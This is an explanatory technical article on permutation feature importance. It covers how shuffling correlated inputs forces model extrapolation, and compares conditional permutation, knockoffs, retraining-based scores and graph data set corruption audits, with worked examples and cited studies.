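The researchers tested this method on classifiers trained to depend on only one input. It identified the right input for all 100 examples from each classifier, as did InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates out the interaction. MM-SHAP, which adds up Shapley values for small pieces of the image and text, identified the right input in only 28% of examples from the classifier that depended on the image. A method that ignores accuracy can therefore still pick the wrong input. This was also an easy test, because the classifiers read simple digits and each had one clearly dominant input.

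The researchers also applied their method to Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, a commercial model, on 47 dermatology cases. With the shortest case descriptions, the image accounted for 42% of the total effect and the text for 30%. With the longest, the image accounted for 16% and the text for 53%. Each group contains only about 16 cases, but the shift suggests that the same model's reliance on images can vary widely depending on how much text accompanies them.

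## Why can a large drop overstate reliance?

Shuffling creates unrealistic examples, such as hot days in January. The model has to extrapolate on these, and its errors count toward the permutation score. Shuffling a whole channel, such as the images, can likewise pair a question about a bus with a picture of a kitchen. If the model gives erratic outputs on such combinations, the score can be far higher than the channel's contribution on real examples.

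In *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) argue against permuting a trained model's inputs when they depend on one another. In one example, a model takes both sex and pregnancy status as inputs, and permuting pregnancy status makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

Sometimes one input is an exact function of others. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes models that analyse flashes of light from particle showers in the atmosphere. One input, DENS, is log₁₀(SIZE/(WIDTH × LENGTH)), and SIZE, WIDTH and LENGTH can also be inputs. Shuffling any one of the four then produces records that violate the formula.

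### Ten features with known coefficients

To measure the distortion, Hooker and colleagues simulated data from a formula they had chosen themselves:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε

The noise ε has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂. Hooker and colleagues generated these two by drawing pairs of normal values with a correlation of 0.9 and converting each value to its percentile.

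Because of this correlation, many combinations of x₁ and x₂ almost never occur. In a sample of 2,000 examples, x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.5 in only one or two. Permuting x₁ raises that number to about 500.

The table gives the score each feature would get if the analyst permuted it in the true formula, with squared error as the loss.

| Feature | Coefficient | Permutation score |
|---|---|---|
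| x₁, x₂ (correlated) | 1 | 0.167 |
| x₃, x₄, x₅ | 1 | 0.167 |
| x₆ | 0 | 0 |
| x₇ | 0.5 | 0.042 |
| x₈ | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| x₉ | 1.2 | 0.240 |
| x₁₀ | 1.5 | 0.375 |

Hooker and colleagues trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model on 2,000 examples, repeated this 50 times, and averaged each feature's rank. When x₁ and x₂ were independent, the features ranked correctly in all three models, with x₁ to x₅ tied. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, they ranked above x₃, x₄ and x₅ in the forest and the neural network, although all five have the same coefficient. In those two models, they often ranked above x₉ too, although its coefficient is larger. The ranking in the linear model stayed correct.

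In a second experiment, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so both should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅. They varied the correlation between the two from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000 examples. In small samples, even a weak correlation made the pair rank above the three stronger features. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, even with 5,000 examples.

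### Why the linear model was not misled

Hooker and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the permutation score of a linear model fitted by least squares. Averaged over all shuffles, the rise in total squared error from permuting feature j is

2β̂ⱼ² Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where β̂ⱼ is the fitted coefficient, xᵢⱼ is the feature's value in example i, and x̄ⱼ is its average. Dividing by the number of examples gives twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so a coefficient of 1 gives the 0.167 in the table.

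*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, gives a short proof. Replacing xᵢⱼ with another example's value x′ changes the prediction by β̂ⱼ(x′ − xᵢⱼ). The other features' terms stay the same and cancel, so their correlation with feature j doesn't matter. The model's original errors drop out too, because least squares makes them average zero and uncorrelated with every input.

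A linear model extrapolates to the empty regions with the same slope it uses everywhere else, and in this simulation that slope is correct. If the true relation were curved, the theorem would still hold for the fitted line, but the line could be badly wrong away from the data.

The theorem also takes the fitted coefficients as given. When two inputs are nearly identical, least squares estimates their separate coefficients poorly, and an error in a coefficient carries over to the score. Here, though, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were accurate to within a few hundredths because the noise was very small and the sample very large.

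### How trees and neural networks fill the gaps

Forests and neural networks err in different ways in the empty regions. To show this, Hooker and colleagues used a simpler formula, y = x₁ + ε, in which x₂ does not affect y but again has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained forests on 200 examples and repeated the simulation 100 times.

A decision tree divides the space of inputs into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average label of the training examples in each box. Suppose permuting x₂ changes its value from 0.1 to 0.9 in an example where x₁ = 0.1. Almost no training examples lie near the new point, so the leaf that contains it must extend to where the data are. In some trees the leaf is tall and narrow, includes examples with low values of both features, and gives a prediction near the correct 0.1. In others it is wide and flat, includes examples with high values of both, and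 gives a prediction near 0.9. If 30% of the trees have the wide leaf, the forest predicts 0.34. Its error has increased, so x₂ gets a positive score although it has no influence on y.

The trees split on x₂ because it predicts y nearly as well as x₁ does in the training data. A random forest also considers only a random subset of features at each split, so x₁ is unavailable at some splits. Splitting on x₂ does little harm to predictions on real examples.

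This explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why both x₁ and x₂ gained importance in the ten-feature simulation. Hooker and colleagues attribute this to the two features reinforcing each other during training. When x₁ rises by 1, x₂ tends to rise by about 0.9, so y rises by about 1.9, compared with 1 for an equal rise in x₃. Splits on x₁ or x₂ therefore separate the labels better, so the trees split on them more often.

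In neural networks, which have no leaves, the problem is high variance. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data from the two-feature formula and found that the networks' predictions differed much more in the empty corners than near the data. They suspect the networks behave like a high-degree polynomial, which can swing wildly outside the range of the points it was fitted to. Squared error turns these swings into apparent importance, because a prediction that is 0.3 too high or too low adds 0.09 to the loss. Even if the networks were right on average, each would give x₂ a positive score.

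Individual conditional expectation plots can show some of this. Each curve traces the prediction for one example as one input changes and the others stay fixed. In these simulations, the curves followed the true relation fairly well where there were data but could be far from it elsewhere.

### Three models of Boston house prices

How much this matters on real data depends on the model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) compared free and restricted permutation on the Boston Housing data, which give house values and 13 features for 506 places. Their main restricted method predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, on a scale transformed to a normal distribution, so each place gets a value that is plausible given its other features.

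They tested a neural network, a random forest and a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. The regression was the most accurate on held-out data, with an R² of 0.92, but extrapolation distorted its importance scores the most. Freely permuting ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised its squared error by about 220. House values in the data have a variance of only 84, so the regression then did far worse than a model that always predicts the average. Under the restricted permutation, ZN's score fell to 0.72 and the crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65. The property tax rate and access to highways became the two most important features.

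Borgonovo and colleagues also plotted the distribution of the model's predictions under both kinds of permutation. Freely permuting ZN gave the regression's predictions a long, heavy tail, which the restricted permutation removed. Shapley values that mix features from different places had the same problem. For one place with a recorded value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the calculation included a prediction of −1,000.

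Theorem 1 doesn't apply to this regression, because it covers only models that add up separate terms for each feature. This regression also includes the products of pairs of features. With 13 features there are 78 such products, so the model had to fit 92 coefficients to about 405 training examples. Large terms can cancel each other on real combinations of features but stop cancelling when only one feature changes.

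Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall for the neural network and the random forest. The network's four most important features were the same under free and restricted permutation. But its score for highway access was about four times as high under free permutation, and they describe that score as inflated.

A gap of that size doesn't by itself show an extrapolation error. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation, they also calculated feature-importance scores for the true formula under restricted permutation. For x₁ and x₂ the score was 0.033, a fifth of the 0.167 under free permutation. The true formula is correct for every input, so none of this gap comes from extrapolation error. Restricted permutation gives lower scores partly because the new values lie closer to the old ones.

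The density plots are better evidence because they can reveal absurd predictions, but they are a weak check on random forests. A forest averages training labels, so it cannot predict a value outside their range. The faulty prediction of 0.34 in the example above would look ordinary in such a plot.

In the repeated simulation, free permutation again inflated the forest's scores for x₁ and x₂, but the neural network's scores stayed close to those for independent features. Hooker and colleagues had found inflation in both models. The network in the repeated simulation had an R² of 0.99 on new data, against 0.85 for the forest. The two groups trained their networks with different software, and small differences in training can change how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

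### A test for extrapolation in random forests

Restricted permutation takes extra modelling, so it helps to know in advance whether an ordinary permutation score is trustworthy. Foote and Krizanc designed TRIP (Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation) to check this for random forests. It measures how far an example lies from the training examples that determine its prediction, which are those in the same leaf:

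D(x) = (sum of distances from x to the training examples in its leaf, over all trees) / (number of those examples, over all trees)

This distance is above zero even for ordinary data, so the analyst needs a baseline for comparison. Before training, the analyst adds a control feature of random numbers between 0 and 1. The control is independent of everything else, so permuting it creates no unusual combinations.

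1. Permute the feature under test and calculate D for every example.
2. Permute the control feature instead and calculate D again.
3. Average the differences between the two distances.
4. Randomly swap the two distances within each example's pair, recalculate the average difference, and repeat many times.
5. The p-value is the share of these random results that are more extreme than the real one.

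A low p-value means that permuting the feature pushes examples further from their training data than permuting the control does.

Foote and Krizanc tried this on simulated data with eight features and 500 examples, where the label was the sum of the features plus noise. When two features were correlated at 0.75 and the others were independent, the correlated pair's p-values were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while each independent feature's median p-value was well above 0.5. The test also worked when the two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle, which depend on each other completely but have zero correlation, so the problem would not have shown up in a table of correlations.

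In another data set of eight features, six formed two blocks of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each block, and the other two were independent. Permutation ranked the two independent features least important, while conditional permutation, which Foote and Krizanc treat as the truth, ranked them most important. If all eight have the same coefficient and variance, Theorem 1 implies they should tie, so neither ranking recovers the coefficients. Agreement between TRIP and conditional scores is therefore only partial evidence that TRIP finds misleading scores.

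When one block had a correlation of only 0.25, its p-values mostly lay between about 0.3 and 0.75, and its permutation scores were slightly inflated. In real data on 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties, the p-values were also much lower for the features whose permutation scores most exceeded their conditional scores (proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol) than for features with little inflation, such as ash and malic acid.

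TRIP fails when there are many features. In high-dimensional data, the distances between points become more similar, so one unusual value hardly changes the total. Foote and Krizanc simulated up to 250 features, in correlated blocks of ten, with 50 to 150 examples. As the number of features grew, the p-values of dependent features rose towards those of independent ones. Larger samples helped slightly, and other distance measures didn't solve the problem.

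Their workaround is to combine the features into a few summary components first. On gene data from prostate cancer patients and healthy people, they kept the 630 most variable of 12,600 genes and reduced them to seven components. The three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between permutation and conditional scores. The test set had only 34 people, so the evidence was weak. Each score also described a group of genes rather than a single gene.

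### Is a response to an impossible input still a fact about the model?

A defender of free permutation can reply that a model is a function, and that its output for a pregnant man is as much a part of that function as any other output. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives this view a causal basis by separating the true features of an object from the values fed into the algorithm. The true features may depend on one another in complicated ways, but the input values are what cause the output, and an analyst can change one without changing the others. On this view, breaking the dependence between inputs is a proper experiment on the model.

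One example is a model that returns x₁ and ignores x₂, used on data in which the two are always equal. Shuffling x₂ creates pairs that never occur in the data, but it leaves every prediction unchanged, so x₂ correctly gets a score of zero.

The reply is sufficient when the question is whether a model uses an input at all. If shuffling a feature changes the output, the model uses that feature, however strange the shuffled examples are. The forest in which the irrelevant x₂ received a score did split on x₂, so the score correctly indicated that the forest used the feature, even though it misrepresented the relation in the data.

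It also suffices when the unusual combinations could occur in practice, for example when a hospital files a report under the wrong patient, or when a person can change one input and leave the rest alone. Chen and colleagues tested the second case with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by two versions of the Shapley value, one that breaks the dependence between features and one that respects it. They then replaced the top-ranked features, up to ten of them, with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the ranking that breaks the dependence.

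The size of a permutation score doesn't measure how much a model relies on an input for its accuracy on real examples. Suppose x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁, both have variance 1, and the outcome is x₁. The models x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂ then make identical, perfect predictions on every real example, but permuting x₂ gives the first a score of 0 and the second a score of 200. Both scores correctly describe the formulas, but the formulas give different predictions only when x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happens in real examples.

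It also does not help an analyst who wants to learn about the world. Hooker and colleagues distinguish their aim from a "model audit", which summarises a fixed model. They treat the permutation score as an estimate of the score the true relation would give, and by that standard the forest's scores for x₁ and x₂ were wrong.

The error matters when researchers use the scores to choose features. A common procedure removes the least important feature, retrains the model, and repeats. With inflated scores, this procedure can keep two correlated features that add little to each other and discard stronger ones. For this purpose, Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining the model, drawing replacement values that fit the other inputs, or preferably both. Drawing such values without retraining can substantially underestimate the importance of highly correlated inputs, according to *Measuring Variable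 Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

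## Does permuting only among similar cases fix the problem?

An analyst can avoid most unrealistic combinations by permuting a channel only among cases that resemble each other on the other channels. For example, the analyst would shuffle pregnancy status only among women, and temperatures only among days in the same season. But the resulting conditional score reflects what the channel adds to the others, whereas an ordinary permutation score reflects how strongly the model responds to the channel.

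Write X₁ for the channel under test and X₂ for all the others, as before. Let X̃₁ be a new value drawn from the distribution of X₁ among cases with the same X₂, without regard to the label. Then

conditional score = E[ L(Y, f(X̃₁, X₂)) ] − E[ L(Y, f(X₁, X₂)) ]

Permuting X₁ only among cases with similar X₂ preserves the relation between the channels. It breaks only the part of the link between X₁ and the label that X₂ doesn't account for.

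*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with hospitals. Hospitals that treat more serious cases have more surgical complications and more deaths, so the two are correlated across all hospitals, but not among hospitals whose patients are equally ill. Suppose a model uses the complication rate partly as a stand-in for severity. Shuffling the rate among all hospitals makes the model's predictions worse, but shuffling it only among hospitals with equally ill patients does not, on average, because the rate carries no further information about deaths once severity is fixed.

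### Two inputs with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose the outcome is y = x₁ + x₂ + e, where e is unpredictable noise, and the model has learned the correct formula, f = x₁ + x₂. Both inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the loss is squared error.

- Ordinary permutation replaces x₁ with an unrelated value. The difference between two independent values has variance 2, so the score is 2.
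- Among cases with the same x₂, x₁ has an average of 0.9x₂ and a variance of only 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The old and new values are two independent draws from this narrower distribution. Their difference has variance 0.38, so the conditional score is 0.38.

None of the gap is extrapolation error, as with the true formula in the ten-feature simulation. At a correlation of 0.99, the conditional score would be 0.04, although the model's coefficients would be the same.

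In the limiting case, x₁ is an exact copy of x₂. Suppose the model reads only x₁, with f = x₁. Once x₂ is known, x₁ has only one possible value, so the redraw returns the original and the conditional score is 0, while the ordinary score is still 2. The conditional score correctly reflects that x₁ adds no information beyond x₂, but x₂, which the model ignores, also scores 0. Conditional scores alone therefore can't show which of the two inputs the model reads.

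### Permuting within groups

The simplest way to approximate the redraw is to sort the cases into groups by their other inputs and permute within each group. In the example, the score for x₁ depends on how finely the analyst divides x₂:

| Equal-sized groups of x₂ | Score for x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary permutation) | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| Exact redraw | 0.38 |

Groups can also be too small. In a group of m cases, a random shuffle gives each case its own value back with probability 1/m, so groups of two halve the score and groups of one reduce it to zero.

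Strobl and colleagues use the random forest's splits to define the groups. Each split divides the data at a cutpoint on one feature, such as a temperature of 15 °C. For each tree, they collect the cutpoints on the features related to the one being tested, extend every cut across the whole data set to form a grid, and permute the tested feature within each cell. In their experiments, they counted a feature as related if its correlation with the tested feature was at least 0.2.

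They tried this on simulated data with 12 features. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with one another and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The next four were independent, with coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary permutation gave the correlated features scores that were much too high. With the grid, the first two features scored almost the same as the two independent features with equally large coefficients (−5).

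Strobl and colleagues count this as a success, but it suggests that the grid only partly conditions on the other features. Once the other three correlated features are known, the first has a remaining variance of 0.132. If the model were the true formula and the feature were redrawn from its exact conditional distribution, it would score 2 × 25 × 0.132 = 6.6, compared with 50 for its independent counterpart and 8 for the independent feature with a coefficient of −2. Coarse grid cells could explain the near tie, but so could a forest that relies on the correlated features more than the true formula does.

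The method changed some rankings on real data. For 310 amino-acid sequences, one property rose from eleventh to seventh of 104, overtaking two others that were correlated with influential properties.

Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, improved the procedure by choosing the related features separately for each tree, using a test that also detects U-shaped relations, which the earlier software could miss. The analyst sets a threshold s between 0 and 1, and a feature joins the grid if 1 − p exceeds s, where p is the p-value of its relation to the tested feature. Every feature joins at s = 0, while none joins at s = 1, which gives ordinary permutation.

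A low threshold can produce too many cells. Five features with three cutpoints each make 4⁵ = 1,024 cells, many of which would hold one case or none, and every score would drift towards zero. Debeer and Strobl saw little sign of this in their simulations, although lowering the threshold s below about 0.8 shrank the scores without changing their pattern. They set the default to 0.95. The same threshold admits more features in larger samples, where even weak relations give small p-values, so they recommend calculating the scores at several thresholds and comparing the patterns.

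### Predicting the channel and permuting the residuals

Another method needs no groups. The analyst trains a second model, ν̂, to predict x₁ from the other inputs, then adds a residual (prediction error) from a randomly chosen case:

x̃₁ = ν̂(x₂) + residual of another case

In the worked example, if x₂ is 1, the predicted value of x₁ is 0.9. Adding a residual of −0.3 from another case gives a new value of 0.6. Borgonovo and colleagues used a version of this method, a restricted permutation, on house prices.

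Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that the new values approach the correct distribution if the second model becomes accurate as the data grow and the residuals are independent of the other inputs. Normally distributed inputs meet the second condition, but many others don't. Suppose 5% of the women in a data set are pregnant and ν̂ predicts pregnancy from sex. It predicts 0 for men and 0.05 for women, so a pregnant woman has a residual of 0.95. Permuting the residuals gives some men a pregnancy value of 0.95, the kind of impossible case the method should prevent. Permuting within each sex avoids this.

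The analyst can train the second model on unlabelled data, which are often more plentiful. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also expect the inputs to relate to one another more simply than to the label, for instance when they all come from the same measuring device.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of an input, generated without using the labels. Swapping any of the inputs with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all inputs and knockoffs unchanged. A knockoff of x₁ therefore has a correlation of 0.9 with x₂, just as x₁ does, but adds no information about the label. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* describes a test by Watson and Wright that uses knockoffs to measure how much a set of features contributes to a model's accuracy, given other features. The test works for any type of model.

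A knockoff doesn't have to be an independent redraw, so the score depends on how the analyst constructs the knockoffs. If the analyst treats both inputs in the worked example alike and makes the knockoffs differ from the originals as much as the definition allows, x₁ scores 0.40 instead of 0.38.

Generating good copies is hard when there are many inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that analysts often assume a normal distribution, which works poorly because the correlations are difficult to estimate. Normalising flows, neural networks that learn a whole distribution, are sound in theory but need many training examples.

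### Images and graphs

All these methods are much harder to apply when the channel is an image or a graph. For the question "What colour is the bus?", an exact redraw requires another photograph that could plausibly have come with that question, perhaps showing a bus of another colour. Few data sets pair the same question with many images, so grouping by question leaves nothing to permute. Predicting the average photograph for a question and adding another photograph's residual produces an overlay of two scenes. An image generator could draw a new bus, but if it nearly always drew red ones, the colours would not match their real frequencies and the score would be wrong.

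A compromise is to condition on only part of the other channel. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) lets the analyst choose any set of variables to condition on, including ones the model never received. Ordinary and conditional permutation are the two extremes of this method. For example, an analyst could shuffle images only among questions about colour. This preserves the relation between the image and the type of question, but it still pairs some questions about the colour of buses with pictures of kitchens.

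A graph often has only one set of edges, so the analyst needs a model of how edges depend on node features. One option is to restrict edge swaps so that the number of links between each pair of feature groups stays the same. This would preserve each node's degree and the tendency of similar nodes to link. Redrawn node features have to fit the features of the neighbours. Lee and colleagues' shuffle within classes doesn't qualify, because it uses the labels and so preserves the relation the test is supposed to break.

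### Which score is the right one?

Janzing and colleagues' causal argument supports ordinary permutation because they treat a model's inputs as things an analyst can change independently. On this view, x₁'s score of 2 is correct because the model responds to x₁ equally strongly at any correlation. König and colleagues partly agree. They write that conditioning on fewer features leads to more extrapolation but gives more insight into the model's mechanism, which they consider highly desirable for purposes such as safety.

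Strobl and colleagues argue that most researchers want to know a variable's effect given the others. Debeer and Strobl hold that neither this effect nor the variable's association on its own is the right measure in general. In their example, a company choosing between two new screening tests for a disease should pick the one more strongly associated with the disease if it can use only one test, but the one that adds more to an established test if it will use the two together. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature*, a letter on terminology, likewise calls high ordinary scores for correlated but ineffective variables "not outright wrong".

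According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025), Verdinelli and Wasserman object that conditional measures understate the importance of correlated features. They correct for this by dividing the score by the variance that the feature has left once the others are known. In the worked example, half the conditional score and the remaining variance are both 0.19, so the result is 1, the squared coefficient of x₁. The result would be 1 at any correlation below 1, but for an exact copy it is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

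Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that analysts sometimes want overlapping features to score lower. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry much of the same information about its price. An analyst who wants to know what each feature adds should discount both, but one who only wants to find useful predictors should not.

### Do both scores pick out the same irrelevant inputs?

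Ewald and colleagues hold that ordinary permutation isn't suited to testing whether a feature adds anything beyond the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that it is, provided the model is optimal. Their argument for squared error is as follows.

1. The optimal model predicts the average outcome for each combination of inputs.
2. If x₁ adds no information once the other inputs are known, this average doesn't depend on x₁, so the model ignores it.
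3. Shuffling an input that the model ignores changes nothing, so the ordinary score is zero.
4. If the average does depend on x₁, shuffling x₁ moves some predictions away from the optimum, and the loss rises.

Ordinary and conditional permutation therefore give a score of zero to exactly the same inputs. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be coin tosses, and let the label be 1 if they differ. On its own, x₁ is unrelated to the label, but its ordinary score is positive because it matters once x₂ is known. The nonzero scores can still be as different as 2 and 0.38, so the two methods can rank the relevant inputs differently.

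The argument assumes that any input that matters affects the average outcome, not just its spread, and that no input is an exact function of the others. When two inputs are identical, many models are optimal, and their ordinary scores can differ greatly, as with the earlier pair x₁ and 11x₁ − 10x₂.

Trained models are only approximately optimal, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated 5,000 examples with ten features, with a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring features. With gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small trees, ordinary permutation gave an irrelevant feature a score of about zero. Ewald and colleagues got a different result from a linear model with products of features, trained on 7,000 examples. Two features, x₁ and x₂, were almost identical and unrelated to the label, but the model had learned the terms 0.36x₁ −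 0.36x₂. These terms nearly cancel on unshuffled data, where the model had an R² of 0.997 and a squared error of 0.01. When x₁ is shuffled, they no longer cancel, and these two terms alone add about 2 × 0.36² = 0.26 to the error. If x₁ were instead redrawn from its exact distribution given the other features, they would add less than 0.001.

A model can thus be almost optimal on real data and far from optimal on shuffled data. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* gives a condition that limits this gap. With every input scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the density of the data must stay between two positive constants for every combination of inputs, so no combination is vanishingly rare. If shuffling makes no combination more than ten times as common, the model's average squared distance from the optimal model is at most ten times as large on shuffled data as on real data. When two features are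 nearly identical, there is no useful limit of this kind.

The paper calls this a strong assumption because it restricts how closely the inputs can depend on one another. Questions and photographs clearly violate it. Conditional permutation doesn't need this assumption, since an exact redraw produces only combinations that occur in real data.

### Double robustness

Conditional permutation requires a sampler, which can also be wrong. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that, for an input that adds nothing to the others, it is enough for either the model or the sampler to be accurate. They call this double robustness.

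- With a valid sampler, the redrawn data have the same joint distribution as the originals, label included. Any model then has the same expected loss on both, and the score tends to zero.
- With a model that ignores the input, the predictions stay the same whatever the sampler supplies, and the score is again zero.

When the model and the sampler are both partly wrong, their errors also largely cancel out. Suppose the outcome is y = x₂ + e, x₁ is irrelevant but again correlated with x₂ at 0.9, and the model has learned 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. The ordinary score of x₁ is 0.018. The conditional score is 0 with an exact sampler and 0.0004 with a faulty one that predicts x₁ as 0.8x₂ instead of 0.9x₂. For linear models and normally distributed inputs, the average error in the score of an irrelevant input is inversely proportional to the square of the number of training examples, so ten times the data makes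 it about a hundred times smaller.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues also tested this on breast cancer data by adding an artificial feature that was a noisy function of the real ones. Their conditional methods gave the artificial feature no importance, however strongly it correlated with them.

This protection covers only irrelevant inputs. A poor sampler gives relevant inputs scores of the wrong size. In the first example, a sampler that ignored the correlation would give x₁ a score of 2 instead of 0.38.

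Double robustness is also more useful for studying the data than for studying the model. The model 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ uses x₁, but a valid sampler gives x₁ a score of zero, and would do the same for 10x₁ − 9x₂. Such a score would mislead an auditor who needs to know whether a lending model uses an applicant's postcode.

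## What changes if the model is retrained on the corrupted data?

A fixed-model test measures how much a trained model uses a channel. Retraining on the corrupted data instead measures how well a new model can learn the task without that channel. An auditor can use a fixed-model test to check whether a bank's model uses postcodes, but the bank would need a retraining test to decide whether to keep collecting them.

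Retraining avoids the extrapolation problem, because the new model was either trained without the channel or learned to ignore its corrupted version. It also needs no sampler. However, it requires another training run for every channel, and the score compares two models instead of measuring what a single model relies on.

### Dropping a channel, or permuting it before training

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe two versions of the test. Let f be the original model, f₋ⱼ a model of the same kind trained without feature j, and f_πⱼ one trained after a shuffle of feature j. Written so that a higher score means a more useful feature, the two measures are

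drop-and-relearn score = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f₋ⱼ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

permute-and-relearn score = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f_πⱼ(xᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

The second version keeps the number of inputs the same. A random forest, for instance, still has as many features to choose from at each split, so a difference in accuracy is less likely to come from a change in the model's size.

Both scores can be far below the fixed-model score. In the earlier example, y = x₁ + x₂ + e, and the two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A model retrained without x₁ learns to predict y as 1.9x₂, because x₂ also predicts most of the variation in x₁.

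| Test of x₁ | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|
| Original model, x₁ permuted | 2 |
| Original model, x₁ redrawn to fit x₂ | 0.38 |
| New model, x₁ dropped | 0.19 |
| New model, x₁ permuted before training | 0.19 |

For linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that the conditional and retrained scores all depend on the same quantity, the squared coefficient times the feature's remaining variance once the other features are known. Their theorem also makes the permute-and-relearn score twice the drop-and-relearn score. This looks like a slip, because with enough data a retrained linear model gives the shuffled column a coefficient near zero and predicts as if the column were absent. The conditional score is twice each retrained score because a redraw gives the model a false value, which adds to the error from losing the true one.

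In the ten-feature simulation, the retrained and conditional measures ranked the features in much the same order for forests, neural networks and linear models. Correlating x₁ and x₂ lowered their ranks under all of these measures but raised them under ordinary permutation.

### Temperature and bicycle rentals

Hooker and Mentch also compared the two kinds of test on real data. They trained a random forest to predict the logarithm of hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, then ranked the features by Breiman's out-of-bag permutation and by permuting and relearning.

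Many features ranked similarly whether they were permuted in the trained forest or a new forest was trained on the permuted data. Temperature was the clearest exception, ranking high in the trained forest and low after retraining. This is probably because the data also include the "feels-like" temperature, the month and the season, from which a new forest can recover most of what the thermometer reading contributes.

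The two ranks are compatible because the original forest did use temperature, but a forest without it would have done nearly as well. The choice of test matters if an analyst keeps only the top few features. Hooker and Mentch point out that the out-of-bag ranking might have led an analyst to keep temperature and discard the year, which could harm the later analysis.

### Audits of graph data sets

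Researchers compare graph neural networks on shared data sets, but a data set is a poor test of these networks if a model can do equally well without the edges. Several groups have therefore corrupted features or edges to study the data sets themselves. This requires retraining, because the groups want to know what a network could learn from the data.

Liu, Cantürk and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Benchmarks in Graph Representation Learning*, applied up to 13 corruptions to each of 49 data sets. Six changed the node features:

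- One replaced them with a constant, one with the node's number of links, and one with a single random number.
- Three kept only part of the variation across the graph. The smooth part changes little between neighbours, the rough part changes sharply, and the third lies in between.

The other seven changed the edges:

- One removed every edge, one linked every pair of nodes, and one rewired half the edges while preserving degrees.
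- Three cut the graph into small neighbourhoods around randomly chosen nodes, which removes long-range connections.
- One separated densely linked communities from each other.

Several of these change the number of feature columns, which a trained network can't accept, so the audit must have involved new training.

For each corruption, Liu and colleagues recorded log₂(corrupted AUROC / original AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The list of these values is the data set's "sensitivity profile". They grouped data sets with similar profiles, which may show that two benchmarks from different fields test the same ability.

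The profile also depends on the network's original performance. If corruption reduces a network to guessing, the value is −0.85 when the original AUROC was 0.9 but only −0.26 when it was 0.6. A hard data set can therefore look insensitive to every corruption. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: if a network is too weak to use a property, its results can't show that the data contain it. They mainly used two standard designs, GCN and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums over neighbours instead of averaging. They repeated the analysis with four others.

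### ENZYMES and MUTAG

Coupette and colleagues built RINGS, a framework for such audits that compares whole distributions of results. They tuned three kinds of network separately on each version of 13 data sets, picked the best for each version, and ran it 100 times. Then they compared the versions using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They call two versions "separable" if the statistic is large enough.

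They corrupted the edges in three ways, by removing them all, connecting every pair of nodes, or replacing them with random edges. They corrupted the features in two ways, by replacing them with random values or giving each node a unique identifier. If a task depends on both features and edges, the original data should give better results than all five corrupted versions. Only three data sets met this requirement on both accuracy and AUROC, and five data sets met none of the requirements for either channel.

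On ENZYMES, a dataset of protein structures to be sorted into enzyme classes, models performed best when trained with all edges removed. The original version came second on AUROC and tied for second with the complete graph on accuracy. Both ways of corrupting the features made the results worse. Coupette and colleagues conclude that the features are informative for this task but the edges are not.

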